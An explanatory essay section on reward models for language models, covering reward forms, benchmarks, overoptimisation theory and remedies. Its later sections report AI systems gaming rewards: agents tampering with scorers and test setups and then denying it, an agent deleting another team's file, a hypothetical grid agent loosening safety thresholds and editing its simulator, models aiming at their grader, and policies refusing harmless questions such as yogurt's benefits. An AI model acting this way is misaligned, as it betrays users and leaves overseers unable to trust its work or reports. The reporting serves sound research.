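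*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers several possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra training examples make the optimisation easier even if they carry no new information. A round of training against the reward model still improved a policy that had already been through DPO when all the comparisons came from a single policy, which counts against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data. Both methods also used the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so better control over that movement cannot be the whole explanation.

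The explanation that survived is that judging can be simpler than producing. Scoring a route through a maze only requires checking that it crosses no walls and reaches the exit, while walking the maze requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good scorer but not to identify the best policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that some fairly simple scorer would rate highly, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that no simple scorer would favour.

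If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing, and the experimenters tested that in two ways. They first cut the task to writing two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan, and training through a reward model then gained about one percentage point at most. Next they used ROUGE as the true reward, and the advantage disappeared completely. A scorer can learn ROUGE only by learning the content of the reference summaries, and a model that has learned that content could write the summaries itself.

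The smaller findings also fit the theory. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one was no better. The prediction that the advantage should vanish with enough comparisons remains untested. The advantage stayed roughly constant as the experimenters added data. They reply that they had too little data to reach that point, which may be true but makes the theory harder to refute.

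### Five ways to produce a reward

The scalar reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into one number, remains in use and can perform very well for its size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model came first. The main drawback of scalar models is that they give no reasons for their scores, so a developer who sees a strange score has little information to help explain it.

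A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons or criteria before it judges. Developers can train one with reinforcement learning. In *C2* (2026), the judge reads a prompt and two responses and names the better one. It receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the recorded preference and −1 if it does not, and another point depends on whether it follows the required format. Training makes reasoning that leads to the right verdict more likely. The training data still consists of comparisons, but the judge can now work through a proof or check a claim before deciding.

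A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) prompts a language model to turn a question and a reference answer into a list of weighted criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model then grades the response on each criterion. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the grades run from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is their weighted average, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

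Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria. The response must say when to call an ambulance (weight 5), should explain the likely causes (weight 3), and would ideally be brief (weight 1). A response that scores 4, 2 and 0 out of 4 earns (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 9 = 0.72. A developer can see which criteria lowered the score. Policies can still learn to exploit a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on rubrics made answers to science questions more complete but less focused.

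A constitution is a set of written principles that applies to every prompt. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses the principles to criticise responses and choose between them. Its choices replace human comparisons and can be used to train an ordinary reward model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, with rubrics giving more detailed criteria for a particular prompt. They also warn that because both are ordinary text, their wording and format can change the scores.

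Finally, a program can check some answers without a judge. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward if the answer passes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that such a check determines whether an answer is correct, but not what to reward or by how much. A developer may also care about style, consistency or the length of the reasoning.

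### Which rewards recent models use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model applies its own reasoning to new cases. A model that grades its own work may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make, which would make those few annotations very important.

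The rewards also affect the finished model indirectly. DeepSeek first trains specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own prompts and rewards. The final model then learns from more than ten of these specialists without receiving rewards itself. It writes its own responses and adjusts its probabilities for each token towards the specialists' probabilities.

DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how the company kept its training methods fixed and built automated pipelines that produce tasks together with solutions and reward signals. It credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to verify. DeepSeek tried no new algorithms in that release, so better ones might also have helped, but the result shows that a leading developer got substantial improvements without better models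 of human preference.

Many systems mix these forms. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC*, for example, is a weighted sum of scores for the rubric (0.5), format (0.2), citations (0.2) and use of search (0.1).

### Where people's preferences still enter

No person compares responses in a system like that, but people's preferences still shape the result.

| Form | What scores the response | What people supply |
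|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A network that outputs one number | Comparisons of responses |
| Generative reward model | A language model that reasons first | Judgements for its verdicts to match |
| Rubric | A language model that grades each criterion | Reference answers, or instructions for writing the criteria |
| Constitution | A language model that applies general principles | The principles |
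| Automatic check | A program | The choice of tasks and of what counts as passing |

The weights reflect a preference, although they look like a technical setting. Suppose one research report scores 0.8 on the rubric, 1 for format, and 0.5 each for citations and search, while another scores 0.6 on the rubric and 1 on everything else. With the weights above, the first earns 0.75 and the second 0.80, so training favours the better-cited report over the one with better content. If the rubric counted for 0.7 and the other three for 0.1 each, the first would win by 0.76 to 0.72. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how much content a reader should give up for good citations, and cannot settle that by measurement.

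Preferences can also enter through the judge. Developers usually pick a judge that has already been through post-training, often on human comparisons. Malik and colleagues found that the abilities a model gains in post-training carry over to reward models built from it. Preferences probably carry over too, in which case a system with no raters of its own still inherits preferences from the judge's raters.

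These newer forms therefore change the third premise of the argument against a complete reward model, which describes a function that developers fit to a sample of people's judgements. A constitution or rubric usually comes from even fewer people than a set of comparisons does, but it is easier to inspect and much easier to revise, since changing a sentence takes less work than collecting 33,000 new rankings. In Shan and Shao's general formulation, the criteria may also depend on the prompt, the subject area and the language, so a developer could in principle set a different standard of formality for replies in Japanese than for replies in English.

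### How researchers test reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking whether it gives the highest score to the best of several responses of known quality. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier test had included. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("focus") and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth set, called ties, contains prompts with many equally good answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green about the same and both well above any wrong answer.

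The table gives four of the results from the benchmark's June 2025 release, as percentages. The first model is a scalar reward model, and the others are language models acting as judges.

| Model | Maths | Instructions | Facts | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
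| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The models differed more in individual categories than their averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the Skywork model on mathematics, where it helps to work through the problem before judging, and 18 points lower on focus. All four models did poorly on precise instructions. A short program can check many of these perfectly, which is a good reason to use one instead. The scores predate all of today's leading models, so they are better evidence of the pattern of strengths than of the current state of the art. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares rubric-based judges on it, but leaves out the ties and sets aside 500 cases for developing its method, so its results are not directly comparable with the original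 table.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness. Its labels come from programs, manual checks and agreement between language models, and it barely tests whether a reward model can pick which of two correct answers people would like more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a much larger benchmark (18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses) that includes human preferences from a varied group of people. It also checked the benchmark against the results of actual training runs, and found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

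Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-n selection, where the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The correlation with performance in reinforcement learning was much weaker. Even a high-scoring reward model often failed to improve the policy if the two came from different base models, and results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. RewardBench 2 also has no section on cultural differences, but researchers have built separate benchmarks for them.

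### An audit of one reward model

A benchmark cannot measure how well a reward model learned its training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined this for a popular open-source dataset and reward model. Anthropic had released the dataset, about 160,800 comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and the OpenAssistant project had trained the reward model on it. The researchers also had a version of the reward model from before it was trained on this dataset.

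Training raised the share of pairs in which the reward model's preference matched the human choice from 57% to 74%. The model still scored the rejected response higher in the other 26%, even though it had been trained on those pairs. (The paper's abstract ties the 26% figure to cases where an AI labeller's choice differed from the human one, but the calculation in the text covers all pairs.) In 8% of pairs, the model's preference matched the human choice before training but not after.

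The "over a quarter" figure is easy to overinterpret. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 74% is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other. Some of the human labels also look doubtful. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs, and it found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. Where it did prefer one response, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. Two separately trained models thus often disagreed with the same human labels. They could share a bias, but careless or arbitrary labels seem a likelier explanation for many of these cases.

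Noisy labels do not explain all of a reward model's errors. When the researchers had another language model reword a sample of the responses without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell by three points, partly because the rewording changed how positive the text sounded. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found a more serious fault in a harmlessness reward model used with the same dataset. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while a second reward model not used in the training gave them negative scores. A policy can learn to exploit a consistent error like this on every prompt, whereas random labelling errors do limited damage because the policy cannot predict them.

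### Is reward modelling the standard route?

Shan and Shao call reinforcement learning from human feedback "the dominant paradigm" for matching language models to human preferences. That is roughly accurate for open-ended tasks if the term includes generative judges and rubrics as well as scalar models. No program can check a condolence letter or a business plan, and the 2020 and 2022 results show why developers stopped relying on imitation and word-matching formulas. DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a different kind of judge, which is still a trained model.

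The description fits mathematics and coding much less well. A developer who can check an answer there has little reason to train a model to predict whether people would approve of it, and recent progress seems to owe a lot to such checks. The argument against a complete reward model is also weakest here, because the solution to an equation doesn't depend on place or time. But a check covers only part of what a user wants. Code can pass every test and be impossible to maintain, and a correct proof can be too terse for the student who asked for it. How clear the code should be and how much the proof should explain are matters of preference, so a developer who wants to reward these qualities needs some kind of judge.

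## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves its responses for a while. As training continues, the average proxy reward keeps rising while the average true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. Reward hacking refers to particular responses that earn a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing what the developer wanted, as the boat did when it circled the lagoon.

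Reward hacking and overoptimisation can each occur without the other. Suppose further training improves a coding model's work by 0.2 points on 95 of every 100 tasks, but on the other five the model learns to rig the tests, which lowers quality by a full point. The true reward still rises by 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.14 on average, so this is reward hacking without overoptimisation. If every answer instead gets slightly longer and slightly worse while its score rises, this is overoptimisation without reward hacking, because each answer still does roughly what the user asked.

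A rising average can therefore hide some bad behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The same models disavowed cheating when asked, so ignorance of what users wanted does not explain their behaviour.

### The gold-reward experiment

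Researchers have to measure the true reward to see it fall, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

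The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

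For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Choosing the best of n responses produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 responses. The gold score would not return to its starting level until d = 4, which would take about 24 million responses. Best-of-n selection is fairly safe because large divergences require so many responses. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

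Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. One might expect a stronger policy to find a proxy's flaws sooner, but a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. (Two sizes are too few to establish a rule.)

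Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation, but here it raised the proxy score at a given distance from the policy's starting point without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

The gold reward in this experiment was a single fixed function, so overoptimisation would remain a problem even if everyone had the same preferences and they never changed. Because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, the experiment leaves out a source of error that matters in practice, which is that human raters can prefer a response that only looks good.

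### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The developer gets less than the proxy promised, but more optimisation never does harm.

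Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might nearly always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and their scores keep rising even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

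"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also discusses policies that actively manipulate the reward model they are trained against. It considers the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and warns that its curves might break down once models are capable of it.

### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one when they repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The comparisons covered up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses each. The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n selection with each proxy, and recorded the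 highest gold reward at any n they tried.

This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger proxies. With noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits explained only around 95% of the variation, and plain ln M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. On either curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

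The full law also includes K, the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The gain in true reward grows as √(min(ln M, K)), so either the amount of data or the allowed divergence limits the gain, depending on whether ln M or K is smaller.

A simplified model explains why. Imagine a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them relevant, so p measures how much prompts overlap. The developer picks M pairs in advance and learns which response in each pair is better. The policy can use that information in any way, but it can move no further than K from a starting policy that ignores reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain is then at most

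σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves. The limit from K uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. The starting policy ignores reward, so under it the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), a property of the bell curve. Therefore

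t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM it knows about, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean on average. (The extra 1 in the formula covers prompts for which none of the compared responses is relevant.)

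A developer can get close to this ceiling by taking √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to rank them all, and choosing the highest-ranked relevant one. When K and M are large, this comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, even with noisy labels.

The table gives the ceiling set by the data, in units of σ.

| Comparisons | Full overlap between prompts (p = 1) | Little overlap (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
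| 10,000 | 4.45 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 3.90 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling by only 21% with full overlap, but by 58% with little overlap, because each prompt then starts with far fewer useful comparisons. The amount of divergence worth using also grows slowly. With full overlap, a hundredfold increase in data raises the K worth using by ln 100 = 4.6, which for best-of-n selection means choosing from about a hundred times as many responses.

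The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. The proofs use an ideal proxy, the best estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against it never lowers the true reward on average. The danger is that a neural network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. The experiments used no human raters and reweighted a fixed policy's responses instead of training a new one, so the law still needs testing in a full training run.

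### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's current average. If a policy's usual responses to a prompt score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but the scores are so close to the average that training barely changes the policy.

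*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

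They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training against an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model can succeed by scoring one good response far above the rest, because training will concentrate on that response even if all the others are ranked in the wrong order.

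To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against five ordinary reward models, a gold reward model, and an altered copy of the gold model that kept its ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They first put all the scores on a common scale. The altered copy was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11, while the ordinary reward models were 59–66% accurate on the policy's own responses and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training against the altered copy raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training against less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training against a proxy raised the gold reward more than training against the gold model itself.

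After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only six reward models, the five ordinary ones and the altered copy that the researchers built to make the point.

A reward model needs enough variance for training to progress and enough accuracy for it to progress in the right direction. Among four public reward models tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. When training on a proxy continued for long enough, the gold reward also levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

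Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why scores on RewardBench 2 tracked best-of-n results much better than results after reinforcement learning. The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the responses that one policy tends to write but give nearly equal scores to those of another, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy.

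### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Skalse and colleagues studied this condition in 2022 and found it very restrictive, according to a summary by Aouad and colleagues. Except in trivial cases, the proxy and the true reward must rank all policies in the same order.

A proxy can rank every response in the same order as the true reward and still give a worse policy a higher average score. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. A policy that always writes B averages 1.5 on the proxy but only 1 on the true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

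The theorem rules out a guarantee for nearly all imperfect proxies, but it does not show how much harm any one of them will do. Its condition covers every pair of policies, including many that training would never produce. In the example, a policy that fully optimises the proxy will always write A, which is also the best response by the true reward.

### How much information a safe objective needs

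*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines fixed objectives based on outcomes in the world, and how much they must contain about the true reward before a highly capable agent can safely maximise them. In its main example, a utility company has an agent maintain the software for an energy grid and rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once someone had thought of them, but it would have to list every such trick in advance.

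The theorem needs three quantities:

- V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe, on a scale with a maximum of 1.
- ε is close to zero. It is an upper estimate of the average true reward if a capable agent maximised an objective unrelated to human preferences.
- q is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.

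If the agent is safe, its objective must contain at least

(1/q) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/q arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify a safe one for each contingency.

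If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, which no company could afford to collect from people. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and developers pretrain language models on far more text than that. Much of this text is relevant to what people want, and reward models start from pretrained models. The paper's numbers are much larger, with terabytes to specify one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Nobody has measured ε or q for a real system, so whether the requirement is prohibitive is a matter of judgement.

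The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. This is plainly false of human preferences. If it were true, reward models would be useless, because they work by generalising from responses that raters saw to similar ones.

The paper recognises the problem and proves a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. The reward is the same throughout a cluster and independent between clusters, and q becomes the highest probability of reaching any one cluster. The paper argues that q would still be tiny, but it assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a cluster has a million outcomes, each of which the agent can reach in one environment in a million. If the same environment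 makes all of them reachable, the factor 1/q is a million. If the environments are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome 63% of the time, and the factor drops to 1.6. A capable agent could probably almost always reach a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now".

A third assumption is that the set of reachable outcomes gives no information about which ones are good. A sequel, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), observes that the present state of the world reflects human preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves and evolved to want things it already contains, such as oxygen. Since an agent starts from this world, the outcomes it can reach should give some information about what people value, which seems hard to reconcile with the earlier theorem.

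Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent maximises it perfectly. The paper acknowledges that a designer who can keep correcting the objective needs to specify less at the start. It also notes that today's systems usually run with frozen parameters after training and do not explicitly maximise anything, though it leaves open whether they might behave as if they did. The theorem is therefore a serious warning about a kind of agent that someone might build, but weak evidence about a chatbot trained for a limited time against a reward model.

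The paper's positive result fits current practice better. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much information and a level of optimisation that together will beat the best a designer could do with no information. The only condition is that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true value. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It agrees with the first half of Gao and colleagues' curves, where optimising against a flawed proxy helps, but it gives no way to find the right level of optimisation.

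The sequel adds a measure of how bad a failure is, called the degree of catastrophe. It measures how far performance falls from the value if nobody deploys an agent towards the much lower value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase scores close to zero, and so would a policy that pads its essays. Most documented overoptimisation of language models is similarly minor.

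### Stopping early, ensembles and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. This works in experiments with a gold reward model because the researchers can measure where the true reward peaks. A developer has to look for the peak using new human judgements, which miss any harm that raters cannot see. The scaling law suggests stopping at a KL divergence of about ln(pM), but nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

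It helps to know how much reward is available at a given distance from the starting policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact answer for the KL-penalised objective. The optimal policy π* satisfies r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging this equation over responses from π*, then over responses from π_ref, and subtracting removes Z and leaves

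gain in reward = β × [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

They also rewrite the gain so that a developer can estimate it before training, from the starting policy's responses alone. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n selection came close to the limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short. Those algorithms therefore moved the policy further than necessary for the reward gained, which adds to the risk of overoptimisation.

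The same analysis shows why a weak KL penalty is risky. The loss from using a proxy in place of the true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β. The optimal policy weights responses by e^(r/β), so overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by e² ≈ 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 when β is 0.1.

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose scores the developer combines. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the members' errors are unbiased, training against a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training against the true reward. If the members share an error, the hacking persists. The experiments they cite are consistent with both results. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the same but also that some hacking remains, because the members tend to make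 the same errors.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors whenever they learn from the same comparisons. If lay raters overrate confident but wrong medical advice, every reward model trained on their choices will probably overrate it too. Ensembles therefore help with mistakes in fitting the reward model but do little about mistakes in the ratings.

A pessimistic developer scores each response by a cautious estimate, such as the lowest score from several reward models, instead of the average. Suppose three reward models give one response 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 9 and 0. The second has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the first has the higher minimum. The disagreement over the second response suggests that it is unlike the training data, and hacks tend to be found among such responses. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on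 the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of response. However, pessimism also penalises responses that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by b × d × ln k. At the point where the gold reward would peak with a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. They derived this from their curves without testing it, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. It is still a good reason to expect 10,000 new comparisons to help more if they are spread over a training run than if they are all collected before it starts.

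### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

All these remedies assume that the policy finds a reward model's errors by trial and error. A capable model might instead learn what its grader (whatever scores its responses) tends to reward, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It compares reward-seeking to a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

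Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained models further on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, written so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how often the models adopted the behaviour that each party preferred.

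The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers expected reward-seeking to increase during the run, because tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. Apollo Research reports that the results indicate reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. To check the method, the researchers also trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward-hack. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preferences rose from 33% to 86%.

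The 33% is interesting because it belongs to the unmodified model. The o3 evidence is more limited because it comes from a single training run without the safety training that a released model would receive, and in real use a model would seldom have such clear information about its grader. Still, the finding exposes a weakness in the usual way of checking reward models. Better accuracy leaves fewer cases where the grader and the developer disagree, but it does not change what a reward-seeking model does in those cases. Tests in which the two agree cannot reveal the problem.

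### Whether the newest models cheat less

In 2026 the most visible reward hacking came from agents that exploited tests and task environments rather than learned models of human preference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, says there were five models and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

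Results that the safety company Gray Swan published on December 1, 2026 look much better for some developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for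 Grok 4.7.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since a test that looks for any cheating will still catch a model that cheats once in a hundred attempts. Gray Swan's figures show that a highly capable model can have a low rate of cheating, which counts against the idea that reward hacking must get worse as models improve. They do not show that cheating is falling across the industry, because they compare different companies' models at one time, and some recent models did very badly.

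Reward hacking rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents tools and tempting shortcuts, rates for 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9%, a far narrower range than Gray Swan found. Developers can train against the kinds of cheating they know about, so a low rate on familiar scenarios is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones, where a flaw in the reward is also most likely to go unnoticed.

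## Approval at the time of rating and benefit afterwards

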